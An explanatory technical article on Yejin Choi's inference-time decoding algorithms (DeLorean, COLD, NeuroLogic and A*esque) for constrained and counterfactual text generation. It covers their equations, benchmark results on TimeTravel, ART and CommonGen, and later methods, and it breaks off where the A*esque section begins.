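# Yejin Choi's constrained and inference-time decoding algorithms, from NeuroLogic to policy adapters

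## What problem were these algorithms meant to solve?

Yejin Choi is a computer scientist who works on language and common sense in AI. Between 2019 and 2023, she and her students and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published a series of algorithms that change how a language model generates text without changing the model itself. DeLorean and COLD fit a passage to the text that comes after it. NeuroLogic and its successor make the output include required words, and Inference-Time Policy Adapters use a small model to adjust the output of a large one. They are called inference-time algorithms because they run while a trained model is in use.

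Choi made the case for this work in keynote talks. Choi (2022) conceded in *David V.S. Goliath*, a keynote abstract for a speech-technology conference, that scale "appears to be the winning recipe in today's leaderboards", but argued that smaller models from universities "can still have an edge over larger industry-scale models" if they get help from knowledge or algorithms. Choi (2023) repeated the claim almost word for word in *Common Sense*, a keynote abstract for database researchers.

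Choi's bet on algorithms, the subject here, is separate from her bet on knowledge. Her example for knowledge was symbolic knowledge distillation, which uses a large model to produce a store of commonsense facts and a smaller commonsense model. According to the 2022 abstract, unsupervised models with the right algorithm can match or beat supervised ones on counterfactual reasoning (what would have happened if), abductive reasoning (what would explain this), and writing under logical constraints.

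That wording mixes two comparisons. "Small" and "large" refer to how many parameters a model has, while "unsupervised" and "supervised" refer to whether anyone trained it on human-written examples of the task. If GPT-2 with a clever search procedure beat the same GPT-2 trained on such examples, that wouldn't show whether it could beat a model a hundred times its size.

### From probabilities to text

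A language model of the GPT type takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one; GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model behind many of these experiments, has 50,257 of them. The network's raw output is a score per token, the logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum gives the probabilities, and the probability of a whole text $y$ after an input $x$ is the product of the steps:

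$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) survey the options in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after sharpening them (a "temperature" below 1) or discarding all but the top few dozen candidates. Beam search keeps the $k$ best partial texts, extends each by every possible token, scores the results and again keeps the best $k$. It usually finds more probable texts than greedy decoding, but a more probable text is not always better. Welleck and colleagues cite a study of translation models in which the single most probable output was often the empty string.

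Developers can adapt a pretrained model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen texts. In this literature, a supervised model is one fine-tuned on human-written examples of the task. An off-the-shelf model has had no further training for the task. Inference-time algorithms are appealing because they might make an off-the-shelf model perform as well as a supervised one, without anyone paying for examples.

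Most of the jobs in question come with a constraint. One can write the aim as sampling from

$$q(y) \propto p(y \mid x)\, c(y)$$

where $c$ scores the finished text. For a hard constraint, such as "contains the word *table*", $c$ is 1 or 0. A soft constraint, such as "leads naturally to this later sentence", allows everything in between.

### Why later text is a problem

In both cases $c$ applies to the whole text, and the model produces text one token at a time. Suppose a text has to end with the word "love", an example from *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025). Write $E$ for the event that it does. The correct probability of the next token $a$ is then

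$$p(a \mid \text{prefix}, E) \propto p(a \mid \text{prefix}) \cdot \Pr(E \mid \text{prefix}, a)$$

The model gives the first factor directly. The second factor is the probability that a text continuing from $a$ will meet the requirement, which the model does not output. Computing it exactly means adding up the probabilities of all the continuations that qualify, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ continuations of ten tokens.

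A requirement on the *start* of a text is easy to meet, because the model can generate onward from the required words. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that it can be far harder to compute the probability that a text meets a requirement on its length. They construct a toy model whose first $m$ tokens are random bits, which stand for true/false settings in a logical formula. If the settings satisfy the formula, the text stops there; otherwise one more symbol follows. The probability that the text stops after exactly $m$ bits is then the number of satisfying settings divided by $2^m$. A fast general method for computing such probabilities would therefore also count the solutions of any logical formula, a problem with no known efficient method. This is a worst-case result and leaves plenty of room for approximations. Current models often meet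 a requirement stated in the prompt, though Pachet and Roy note near misses, such as a line of verse with one syllable too many or too few.

Enforcing a constraint token by token doesn't remove the difficulty. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) uses the example of a banned word. Setting the word's probability to zero at every step guarantees that it never appears. But the model still chooses the earlier words as if the banned word were allowed, so it may reach a point where that word is the natural one to use next.

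### TimeTravel

Choi's group encountered this problem in story rewriting. *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019), with Choi as senior author, introduced the task and a dataset for it called TimeTravel. Each example starts with a five-sentence story. The first sentence sets a premise, the second adds a circumstance, and the last three are the ending. A new second sentence then contradicts the old one, and the task is to rewrite the ending with as few changes as possible so that the story makes sense again.

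In the paper's lead example, Pierre loves Halloween and decides to be a vampire, so he gets a black cape and white face paint. If he decides to be a werewolf instead, a brown sweater would suit him better than the cape, but anything in the ending that would happen in either costume should stay the same. In another example, a mother wants her baby's ears pierced, takes her to a studio and loves the diamond studs. When the story is changed so that the mother dislikes the idea of piercing, the human rewriter gives the baby diamond stickers instead, and she loves the fake earrings.

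The demand for minimal edits does the real work in the test. Without it, a model could ignore the old ending and write any fluent continuation, which takes no understanding of how the original events hung together. To change only what needs changing, a writer has to work out which later events depended on the altered fact and which did not; Qin and colleagues call the second kind causally invariant. They also preferred rewriting to multiple choice because models had a record of passing multiple-choice tests by exploiting quirks in how people wrote the wrong answers. A later formulation by Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting and Improving the Causal Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, makes the tension explicit. The new ending $E'$ should maximise

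$$P(E' \mid P, C') + \lambda\, \mathrm{sim}(E', E)$$

where $P$ is the premise, $C'$ the new circumstance, $E$ the old ending and $\lambda$ the weight on staying close to it. A left-to-right model gives the first term for free. The second compares two complete endings, one of which does not exist yet.

Qin and colleagues built the dataset from ROCStories, a collection of about 100,000 five-sentence stories, with workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk. One group wrote the contradicting sentence, which had to stay on topic, fit the premise, and contradict at least one sentence of the ending. A second group checked that sentence and then edited the ending. Workers were paid 24 cents for the first step and 36 for the second. This produced 29,849 rewritten endings, with 16,752 for training and the rest for development and testing, where each story has several rewritten endings. Another 80,115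 contradicting sentences have no rewritten ending and are meant for training without examples of the finished task.

The baselines were 14 variants of three models: the original GPT and the small and medium sizes of GPT-2. All of them decoded by sampling. Crowdworkers rated 100 outputs per variant from 1 to 3 on whether the new ending kept to the premise, stayed relevant to the old plot, and respected the changed sentence. These are the averages for medium GPT-2, the largest of the three, next to human-written endings:

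| Version of medium GPT-2 | Premise | Old plot | Changed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 2.435 | 1.615 | 2.045 |
| Fine-tuned on ROCStories | 2.580 | 1.790 | 2.070 |
| Same, plus the contradicting sentences | 2.395 | 1.650 | 1.945 |
| Trained to reconstruct the old ending, plus the contradicting sentences | 2.780 | 2.595 | 1.660 |
| Supervised on rewritten endings | 2.750 | 2.620 | 1.820 |
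| Human writers | 2.830 | 2.545 | 2.520 |

No version did well on the last two columns at once. In one example, Rob trips over another player in a football match, apologises, and plays the best game of his life. The changed sentence has him learning the guitar. In the ending from off-the-shelf medium GPT-2, Rob went on tour with a band called The Muffs. In the supervised version's ending, he tripped over the guitar during the song, apologised, and played the best song of his life. This kind of word swap explains how all three supervised models could score higher than people on relevance to the old plot. When judges compared endings side by side for how well they fit the changed sentence, they preferred the human one 52% of the time and the supervised model's 10%. They also slightly preferred the off-the-shelf model to the supervised one, 33.5% to 26.5%.

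Qin and colleagues concluded that more paired examples alone would not solve the task, and that models of the time relied on frequent patterns in language without grasping the causal chain. The second conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, at least for the off-the-shelf models. They were given only the premise and the changed sentence, not the old ending, so it is unsurprising that their output diverged from it. The low plot scores show that there was no obvious place to put the old ending, because GPT-2 continues the text before it and had not been trained to follow an instruction to revise. A decoding algorithm that could pull the output towards a given ending would fill that gap.

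Model size also helped within this narrow range. Medium GPT-2 beat both smaller models on the changed sentence under every kind of training that all three received. Two workers rated each item, with only moderate agreement, so the small differences in the table mean little, but noise is unlikely to explain the full-point difference on plot.

The paper's other lasting result is that word-overlap scores do not track how well a rewritten ending respects the changed sentence. BLEU counts the short word sequences that an output shares with reference texts, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words they have in common, allowing gaps. Across 800 rated endings, ROUGE-L correlated with human ratings at 0.75 for plot but −0.14 for respecting the changed sentence, and BLEU at 0.68 and −0.18. This is because a good rewrite keeps most of the old ending, so copying the old ending scores well.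 The supervised models got BLEU scores between 77 and 80, while the human writers got 65. Later claims of progress on TimeTravel that rest on word overlap therefore deserve suspicion. BERTScore, which compares texts through a neural network's internal representations, correlated positively with human ratings on all three questions, but only at 0.11 for the changed sentence.

### How models do on it now

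By 2023, plain prompting had caught up with the first specialised algorithms. *The Magic of IF* (2023) tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, by presenting the story as a program with branches. On a version of the task with one-sentence endings, Codex reached a BERTScore of 79.5, compared with 73.7 for DeLorean and 73.5 for COLD.

Two papers from 2026 disagree about what a good rewrite is. *DTO* (Girard and Piccardi, 2026) still judges a rewrite by its closeness to the human endings. By that standard, a fine-tuned BART with 0.4 billion parameters beat both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It scored 61.5 on ROUGE-L, against 46.9 for GPT-4o without examples and 50.7 for Gemini at its best. But BART had supervised training for the task, and ROUGE-L rewards copying. The paper also compares each output's closeness to the correct ending with its closeness to the old one. This version of BART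 was about 15 points closer to the old ending, and GPT-4o was only 8 points closer. GPT-4o had the opposite fault and tended to embellish, once at such length that its ending broke off unfinished.

In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) dropped overlap as the main measure. They had Gemini 3 Flash grade endings from 1 to 3 on logic, rational connection between events, and narrative completeness, and used the lowest grade as the score. Human endings averaged 2.81. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families, scored between 1.94 and 2.22 without fine-tuning, and adding examples to the prompt brought no consistent gain. Supervised fine-tuning reproduced the 2019 result almost exactly, with completeness rising and logic falling in all three models. In one test story, Kimmy's plane to Paris crashes and kills everyone on board, but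 the fine-tuned Llama's ending has her excitedly visiting museums and shopping.

Reinforcement learning did better, raising the scores to between 2.43 and 2.55. Liu and colleagues had each model write 16 endings per story and used a second model's grades for narrative structure as the reward. In a blind comparison, a human judge preferred the resulting Llama endings to the supervised ones 72% of the time. But the models mostly wrote good new endings instead of making minimal edits. ROUGE-L against the human endings dropped from 0.50 for the original Llama to 0.30 after reinforcement learning, and the other two models ended below 0.20. Whether this solves the 2019 task depends on how much weight one puts on $\lambda$.

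Neither paper tested a leading model of 2026, and such a model would probably no longer make the mistake of sending Kimmy shopping. The closest evidence comes from *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which used a harder and looser test of 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have followed if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1. Models lost points for missing causal steps and for reverting to how the world actually is.

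## How can a left-to-right model take account of what comes later?

On TimeTravel, off-the-shelf GPT-2 had no way to use the old ending, and fine-tuned GPT-2 mostly learned to copy it. *Back to the Future* (Qin, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) took a different approach with an algorithm called DeLorean. GPT-2 writes a draft, and DeLorean measures how badly it fits the later text and adjusts it to fit better. DeLorean computes the adjustments by backpropagation, as in training, but applies them to the draft's logits instead of the model's parameters.

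They tested DeLorean on TimeTravel and on ART, a gap-filling task that Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) had built for *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* from the same five-sentence stories as TimeTravel. Each of ART's 20,000 items gives the first and last sentences of a story, and the task is to explain what happened in between. The dataset contains more than 200,000 explanations. In the multiple-choice version, the 2019 paper's best model picked the right explanation 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% for people. In the other version, the model has to write the explanation itself.

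In one item, Ray is making his daughter a swing, and later he runs to her to make sure she is okay. A reader will guess that she got hurt on the swing, but a model given only the first sentence could just as well write that she loved it.

### How DeLorean revises a draft

Here $X$ is the first sentence, $Z$ the later one and $Y$ the missing one. GPT-2 first continues $X$ for 15 tokens. DeLorean keeps the full list of logits at each position, $\tilde{y}_n$, instead of choosing words, because logits can be adjusted in small steps. When GPT-2 takes this soft draft as input, the input at each position is an average of all the word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the network), weighted by the probabilities that the logits imply.

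Then comes the backward pass. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ gives a single number for how badly the draft fits $Z$. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, works out how that number would change with each logit in the draft. DeLorean moves the logits a small step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\tilde{y}_n^{\,b} = \tilde{y}_n^{(t-1)} - \eta\, \nabla_{\tilde{y}_n} \mathcal{L}(X, \tilde{Y}^{(t-1)}, Z)$$

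Here $t$ counts the rounds. For ART, the loss is the improbability of the later sentence, according to GPT-2, after the first sentence and the draft:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \log p(z_k \mid X, \tilde{Y}, z_{<k})$$

A draft in which the daughter falls makes it more probable that Ray runs to check on her, so the loss goes down.

The backward pass takes no account of whether the draft still reads as English. That is the job of the forward pass. Moving from left to right, GPT-2 reads $X$ and the draft so far and computes fresh logits $\tilde{y}_n^{\,f}$ for the next position. DeLorean mixes the two sets:

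$$\tilde{y}_n^{(t)} = \gamma\, \tilde{y}_n^{\,f} + (1-\gamma)\, \tilde{y}_n^{\,b}$$

The mixture becomes part of the input for the next position, so a change early in the sentence affects the rest of it. DeLorean ran 20 rounds on ART, with 20 gradient steps in each. It set $\gamma$ to 0.88, so each mixing keeps only 12% of a gradient step. After a few rounds, a step has almost no effect unless it changed an earlier position and that change affected GPT-2's predictions for later ones.

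Each round gives one candidate sentence, and DeLorean finally chooses among the 20 using BERT, a Google model trained partly to judge whether one sentence follows another. It picks the candidate $Y$ with the highest $c(XY, Z) + c(X, YZ)$, where $c(A,B)$ is BERT's score for $B$ following $A$.

TimeTravel needs a different loss, because there the later text is an old ending to preserve. *Back to the Future* uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

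$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(Z \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde{Y}/\tau)\big)$$

Softmax turns logits into probabilities, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The old ending puts all its probability on one token per position, so the formula reduces to the negative log-probability that the draft gives to the old token at each position. The backward pass therefore pulls the draft towards the old wording, while the forward pass starts from the changed story and pulls the draft towards what now makes sense. In one story, Zeke's Halloween party becomes a *Game of Thrones* party, and in DeLorean's ending he dresses as a Stark instead of a skeleton. The loss is crude because it compares the two endings position by position, so one inserted word misaligns everything after it.

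### Did it match supervised models?

Crowdworkers rated explanations for 100 ART items, on a scale that *Back to the Future* converts to run from 0 to 1. Every system in this table used medium GPT-2:

| Source of the explanation | Fits earlier sentence | Fits later sentence | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf, later sentence placed first | 0.233 | 0.103 | 0.108 |
| Same, best of 20 according to BERT | 0.474 | 0.238 | 0.236 |
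| DeLorean | 0.522 | 0.325 | 0.297 |
| Supervised on ART | 0.510 | 0.375 | 0.314 |
| Human writers | 0.879 | 0.823 | 0.783 |

Without any examples of the task, DeLorean scored 0.297 on overall coherence, close to the supervised model's 0.314. But in direct comparisons, judges preferred the supervised model's explanation 36% of the time and DeLorean's 21%, with the rest tied. DeLorean was built to fit the later sentence, but the supervised model did better at that. DeLorean had a small lead only in fitting the earlier sentence, which GPT-2 can do anyway. A second supervised model, with added commonsense knowledge, scored slightly below DeLorean in the ratings (0.286) but beat it in direct comparisons, 31% to 25%. All three models did far worse than people, and judges preferred DeLorean's explanation to the human one 3% of the time.

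Most of DeLorean's improvement over plain GPT-2 came from ranking the outputs rather than from gradients. Letting BERT choose among 20 ordinary GPT-2 outputs raised overall coherence from 0.108 to 0.236, about two-thirds of the way to DeLorean's score. In direct comparisons with that ranked baseline, judges preferred DeLorean 27% to 23%, a difference within the noise for 100 items. *Back to the Future* says in a footnote that ranking was essential to good performance. The gradients also helped, raising ratings for fit with the later sentence from 0.238 to 0.325.

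On TimeTravel, DeLorean's endings scored well for both coherence with the changed story (1.66 on average) and minimal editing (1.54), which no baseline managed. Plain GPT-2 with BERT ranking was more coherent (1.80) but kept less of the old plot (1.25). A baseline trained to reconstruct the old endings copied them word for word in 84% of cases and scored 1.23 for coherence. Judges found DeLorean's endings more coherent than the supervised model's by 25% to 17%, but on minimal editing they favoured DeLorean in only 4% of comparisons.

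Choi's claim that unsupervised models can match or beat supervised ones holds here in a limited way. DeLorean beat a supervised model on coherence in story rewriting, but that model was a weak baseline because it tended to copy. On ART, DeLorean came close to a supervised model. Both results are for a single model size.

### COLD: one score for the whole text

DeLorean uses $\gamma$ to weight its forward and backward passes, which favor different outputs, rather than defining a single objective. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) combines all the requirements into one function and samples texts that score well on it.

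The function defines an energy-based model. Such a model gives each text $y$ a number, its energy $E(y)$, and makes low-energy texts more probable:

$$p(y) \propto \exp(-E(y)), \qquad E(y) = -\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(y)$$

Each $f_i$ measures how well the text meets one constraint, with higher values for better texts, and $\lambda_i$ is that constraint's weight. One can add or remove constraints without training anything. But turning energies into probabilities requires dividing by a sum over all possible texts, which is infeasible for the same reason as the exact calculation for "love".

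Langevin dynamics avoids the sum. It is a way of drawing samples by moving downhill on the energy while adding random noise. The slope at a point doesn't depend on the missing sum, and with the right amount of noise, the process in the long run spends time in each region in proportion to its probability. COLD applies it to a soft draft like DeLorean's:

$$\tilde{y}^{(n+1)} = \tilde{y}^{(n)} - \eta\, \nabla_{\tilde{y}} E(\tilde{y}^{(n)}) + \epsilon^{(n)}$$

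COLD ran for 2,000 steps with a step size $\eta$ of 0.1. The level of the noise $\epsilon^{(n)}$ started at 1 and fell in stages to 0.01, so the search ranged widely at first and settled down later.

For ART the energy combines four terms:

$$E(\tilde{y}) = -\big[\,0.3\, f_{\rightarrow} + 0.2\, f_{\leftarrow} + 0.48\, f_{\text{future}} + 0.02\, f_{\text{n-gram}}\,\big]$$

(The paper's own equations for the individual tasks leave out the minus sign. Taken literally, they would push the text away from its constraints.)

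The first term is for fluency:

$$f_{\rightarrow}(\tilde{y}) = \sum_t \sum_v p(v \mid X, \tilde{y}_{<t}) \log \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde{y}_t)(v)$$

COLD's left-to-right term rewards a draft whose probabilities at each position agree with GPT-2's predictions from the text so far. The term $f_{\leftarrow}$ does the same with a second model, trained to predict text from right to left. This model reads about Ray's dash to his daughter before it predicts the words that lead up to it. The future-token term is the log-probability of the later sentence after the draft, which is DeLorean's ART loss with the sign reversed. The n-gram term rewards shared words or word sequences, using a smooth approximation to BLEU. On ART, it rewards important words from the later sentence. In story rewriting, COLD drops the future-token term and uses the n-gram term to reward two- and three-word sequences from the old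 ending. These sequences are rewarded even if they have moved, which DeLorean's position-by-position loss didn't allow.

After 2,000 steps the draft is still a grid of logits, and taking the top word in each position can give broken sentences. COLD therefore goes through the positions from left to right and, from GPT-2's $k$ most probable next tokens, picks the one with the highest logit in the draft. On ART $k$ was 2, so at each of ten positions COLD could only use one of GPT-2's two most probable tokens or a keyword from the later sentence, since those keywords were always allowed. GPT-2 then finished the sentence on its own. Raising $k$ to 100 lowered grammar ratings from 4.38 to 3.80 on a five-point scale and didn't improve overall coherence.

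### What COLD gained, and what it cost

Qin and colleagues compared COLD with DeLorean and with a baseline that ignored the later text. Crowdworkers rated 200 examples per task, on a five-point scale for ART and a three-point scale for rewriting:

| Method | ART: fits earlier sentence | ART: fits later sentence | ART: fits both | Rewriting: coherence | Rewriting: minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
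| Ignores later text | 3.95 | 2.68 | 2.70 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| DeLorean | 4.23 | 2.83 | 2.87 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| COLD | 4.00 | 3.06 | 2.96 | 2.12 | 1.82 |

COLD's advantage on ART is in fitting the later sentence, as it should be, but its overall lead of 0.09 is small. One of its best outputs shows how the method can use what comes later. Arnold is scared of cats, and in the last sentence he dumps his girlfriend. Both other methods wrote that Arnold was afraid of the dark, while COLD's slightly ungrammatical sentence gave him a girlfriend "who was a cat lover".

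When rewriting story endings, COLD produced more coherent text than DeLorean for the same amount of editing, but less coherent text than a method that ignored the old ending. In one story, Tom keeps beating Peyton at football, and Peyton never gives up. When the changed sentence makes Peyton the winner, COLD's ending says that Tom never gave up, while DeLorean's says that Tom was a great quarterback. This test was easier than the original one because Qin and colleagues kept only the first of the three sentences in each ending to save computation. That left little need to decide which later events still hold.

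Neither task included a supervised model, so the comparison also provides little evidence about how COLD performs against one. The paper describes DeLorean as having beaten a wide range of supervised methods on ART, which is more than DeLorean's own results showed. Selection again played a part, since COLD drew 16 samples per ART item and 32 per story, and kept the one that GPT-2 scored as most likely in context. Qin and colleagues describe the baseline as a plain continuation of the first sentence, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the gradients from that of choosing among many samples.

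One sample took 33.6 seconds with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 32 samples would take about 18 minutes for one short sentence.

### What later methods kept

Neither task needs these decoding algorithms any more. Prompting had overtaken both algorithms on one-sentence rewriting by 2023, as the earlier comparison with Codex showed. For ART, *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) gave current models one direct instruction and no special decoding. A language model acting as judge chose the explanations from GPT-5.4 and from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters over the human ones in 71.3% of pairs. It chose even the 8-billion-parameter Llama's explanations in 46%. In the multiple-choice version, GPT-5.4 scored 87.2%, below the human score of 91.4%. None of the models reached 4 on BLEU-4, where the supervised GPT-2 of 2020 scored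 3.46, so word overlap is as poor a measure of quality on ART as on TimeTravel.

The most likely reason for the change is that these models can use a later sentence that appears in the prompt. DeLorean's developers had tried this with GPT-2, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They put the later sentence before the first one, both for the baseline in the table and for DeLorean itself, and found that it made only a minor difference.

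Researchers continued to use gradient-based sampling for other purposes after some criticism of COLD's foundations. In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) showed that COLD doesn't sample from its intended distribution. That distribution covers real texts, with one actual word in each position. COLD moves through a continuous space that also contains blends of words, where the same energy formula can define a very different distribution. In a toy language with two words, where Du and colleagues could calculate the correct distribution, COLD's samples were far from it. They proposed samplers that consider only real words and accept or reject each proposal with a probability that corrects the error. In their experiments, these samplers generally produced more fluent text and met the constraints better.

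COLD's noise schedule also makes it closer to ordinary optimisation than to sampling for most of the run. In standard Langevin dynamics, the step size determines the amount of noise, and a step size of 0.1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45. COLD's noise is below that from iteration 500 onwards.

*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) uses gradients without a soft draft. It uses the gradient of the constraint to choose a guide sequence of real tokens. The model then generates new text from left to right, with a penalty on tokens whose embeddings are far from the guide's, and the two steps alternate. On a test that required a given keyword, COLD succeeded every time, but with a perplexity of 242 (perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better). The new method succeeded 99% of the time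 with a perplexity of 23.

In *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) kept COLD's update on the logits but replaced the hand-written constraints with a reward model, a network trained to score answers. Their energy combined the reward with the language model's log-probability. They started from a complete answer and needed only 10 to 50 steps, or about 5 to 9 seconds per answer with an 8-billion-parameter model. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy on 200 grade-school maths problems rose from 32% to 58%. Sampling 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward gave 57%, so the gradients added almost nothing there. On harder competition problems, the gradient method scored 32%, compared with 27.5% for the model on its own, while picking by reward lowered the score to 16%.

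Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, removed the noise. Their method drafts a full solution to a maths problem, adjusts all its logits by gradient descent and redraws only the first token. If that token changes, the model writes a new continuation and keeps the change only if the reward goes up. Then the method moves to the next token. Wang and colleagues split the gradient at each position into three parts, which come from the earlier text, the later text and the reward. The part from the later text carries information back to earlier tokens, as DeLorean's backward pass did.

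With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model tuned to follow instructions, the method solved 80.4% of a 500-problem maths set. Greedy decoding solved 71.2%, and picking the best of eight answers by reward solved 77.8%. The reward model rejected 29% of the changes suggested by the gradients, against about 66% of changes drawn without them, so the gradients clearly have an effect. But generating several answers and choosing one again gave most of the gain over greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues report up to 40% fewer model calls than such methods need, but they count a pass over a whole solution as equal to generating one token, which favours a method that relies on whole-solution passes. The language model and the reward model must also share a vocabulary, and the software that serves language models would need redesigning to run gradient descent.

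Gradients don't help when the constraint is a program that returns only yes or no, such as a syntax checker. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) presents a method that draws a token, runs the checker and draws again if the token fails, so it usually checks only a small part of the vocabulary. At each step, the method also estimates how much of the model's probability falls on tokens that pass, which helps to correct for choices that are allowed now but make the constraint hard to meet later. It runs faster when the model is already good at meeting the constraint.

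## How can a decoder make required words appear?

DeLorean and COLD deal mainly with soft constraints, but a required word is a hard constraint. Lu, West and colleagues (2020), with Choi as senior author, developed *NeuroLogic Decoding*, a search method that handles required and banned words. They started from the observation that a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of recipes still added ingredients that weren't on the list it was given. Fine-tuning makes the output resemble the training examples, but it doesn't single out the rule that those examples follow.

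### Clauses and search

NeuroLogic takes its requirements as a logical formula. The basic unit is a statement that a certain word or phrase occurs in the text, or that it doesn't. Statements joined by "or" form a clause, and the text has to satisfy every clause. For a sentence with a dog and a frisbee but no cat, the formula is

$$(\text{dog} \lor \text{dogs}) \land (\text{frisbee} \lor \text{frisbees}) \land \neg\,\text{cat}$$

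This amounts to propositional logic, though the paper calls it predicate logic. Each statement is true or false of a given text, and "for all ingredients" is shorthand for a finite list. A formula that requires the words "dog" and "catch" can't specify that the dog does the catching.

While the text is still growing, each clause is in one of four states:

| State of the clause | Reason | Example |
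|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfied for now | A required word can still appear | "A man" has no dog yet |
| Unsatisfied for good | A banned word has appeared | "A cat" |
| Satisfied for now | A banned word could still appear | "A man" has no cat so far |
| Satisfied for good | A required word has appeared | "A dog" |

The search is a variant of beam search in which NeuroLogic cuts the extended texts back to $k$ in three stages. Pruning removes any text that has violated a clause for good, as well as texts that rank too low on probability or on the number of satisfied clauses. Grouping sorts the rest by exactly which clauses they have satisfied for good. Selecting takes the best text from each group in turn until the beam is full. Within a group, the score is

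$$s = P(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \lambda \max_{a} \frac{|\hat a|}{|a|}$$

Here $a$ ranges over the required phrases still missing, and $\hat a$ is the opening part of $a$ that the text currently ends with. If "apple tree" is required, a text ending in "apple" gets a bonus of $\lambda/2$.

In an invented example, a decoder with a beam of three has written "A", and the probabilities for the next word are 20% for "man", 10% for "woman", 8% for "boy", 3% for "cat" and 2% for "dog". Ordinary beam search would keep "A man", "A woman" and "A boy". NeuroLogic discards "A cat". If its other cut-offs are loose enough, it puts the three candidates that name people in one group and "A dog" in another, then keeps "A man", "A dog" and "A woman", even though "boy" was four times as probable as "dog".

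A few words later, the beam might contain "A man throws a" and "A dog catches a". Adding "frisbee" to both puts them in different groups, because only the second contains "dog". The first can still add it by ending with "to his dog". At the end, NeuroLogic returns the highest-scoring text among those that satisfy the most clauses, so it passes over a fluent sentence about a man and a ball that satisfies fewer.

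Grid beam search, an earlier method, grouped texts by how many required words they contained, not by which ones. Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, show that a text containing a rare required word is therefore compared with texts containing a common one, and usually ranks below them. As a result, the decoder leaves the rare words until the end, where they may fit badly. Using a separate beam for every combination of required words avoids this, but the number of beams doubles with each added word.

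NeuroLogic groups candidates by the combination of clauses they satisfy, but all the groups share $k$ places in the beam. When there are more groups than places, some groups get none. Lu and colleagues give the running time as $O(Nk)$ for a text of $N$ tokens, the same as for beam search. That figure counts only calls to the language model, not the work of tracking clauses for every candidate.

### What NeuroLogic achieved

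The main test was CommonGen, a 2020 dataset that Choi helped to create. A system gets about four everyday words, such as *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*, and has to write a plausible sentence that uses them all in any inflection. Coverage is the average share of the words that appear. These are the results for GPT-2:

| Model and decoder | Coverage | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, beam search | 82.2% | 24.7 |
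| Supervised, grid beam search | 97.2% | 16.8 |
| Supervised, NeuroLogic | 97.7% | 26.7 |
| Off the shelf, beam search | 8.3% | 1.5 |
| Off the shelf, NeuroLogic | 96.0% | 23.5 |

Earlier constrained decoders could already include most of the required words, but doing so made their sentences worse. NeuroLogic included the words and improved the sentences too. The rise in coverage from 8.3% to 96.0% overstates the improvement, because the baseline, off-the-shelf GPT-2 with beam search, did not use the word list.

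The off-the-shelf model with NeuroLogic scored slightly lower on BLEU-4 than the supervised model with beam search. It scored higher, at 25.1, only after further training on CommonGen's sentences without their word lists. That training is "unsupervised" in a weaker sense, since people still had to write the sentences.

According to the abstract, unsupervised models with NeuroLogic often outperform supervised ones "even when the latter is based on considerably larger networks". This claim is based on comparing smaller off-the-shelf GPT-2 models that used NeuroLogic with larger supervised GPT-2 models that used beam search. The largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger models also improved considerably with NeuroLogic. On this task, which consists largely of including the words on a list, a better decoder made up for a smaller model as long as the larger model didn't use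 it too.

Two other experiments show how much depends on the information in the formula, which came from outside the decoder. For recipes, Lu and colleagues required every listed ingredient and banned all others. Invented ingredients fell from 14.3% of the number listed to 0.6%, and coverage of the listed ones rose from 86.5% to 95.8%. The other experiment was on translation into German, where systems often call a female doctor *Arzt*, the male form, instead of *Ärztin*. A separate model inferred each person's gender from the English pronouns, and NeuroLogic required the matching form and banned the other. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 91.0%, and to 95.0% when the researchers supplied the true genders.

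### Looking a few words ahead

NeuroLogic rewards a text for a required word only once the word has begun, which may be too late. In an example from *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021), the text must still include "snow". The model assigns "summer" a higher probability than "winter" as the next word, but a sentence about winter is much more likely to include "snow".

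Their algorithm borrows from A\* search, a 1968 method for finding the best path through a network. A\* ranks each partial path by its cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. A\*esque gets its estimate by letting the model continue each candidate for $\ell$ more tokens:
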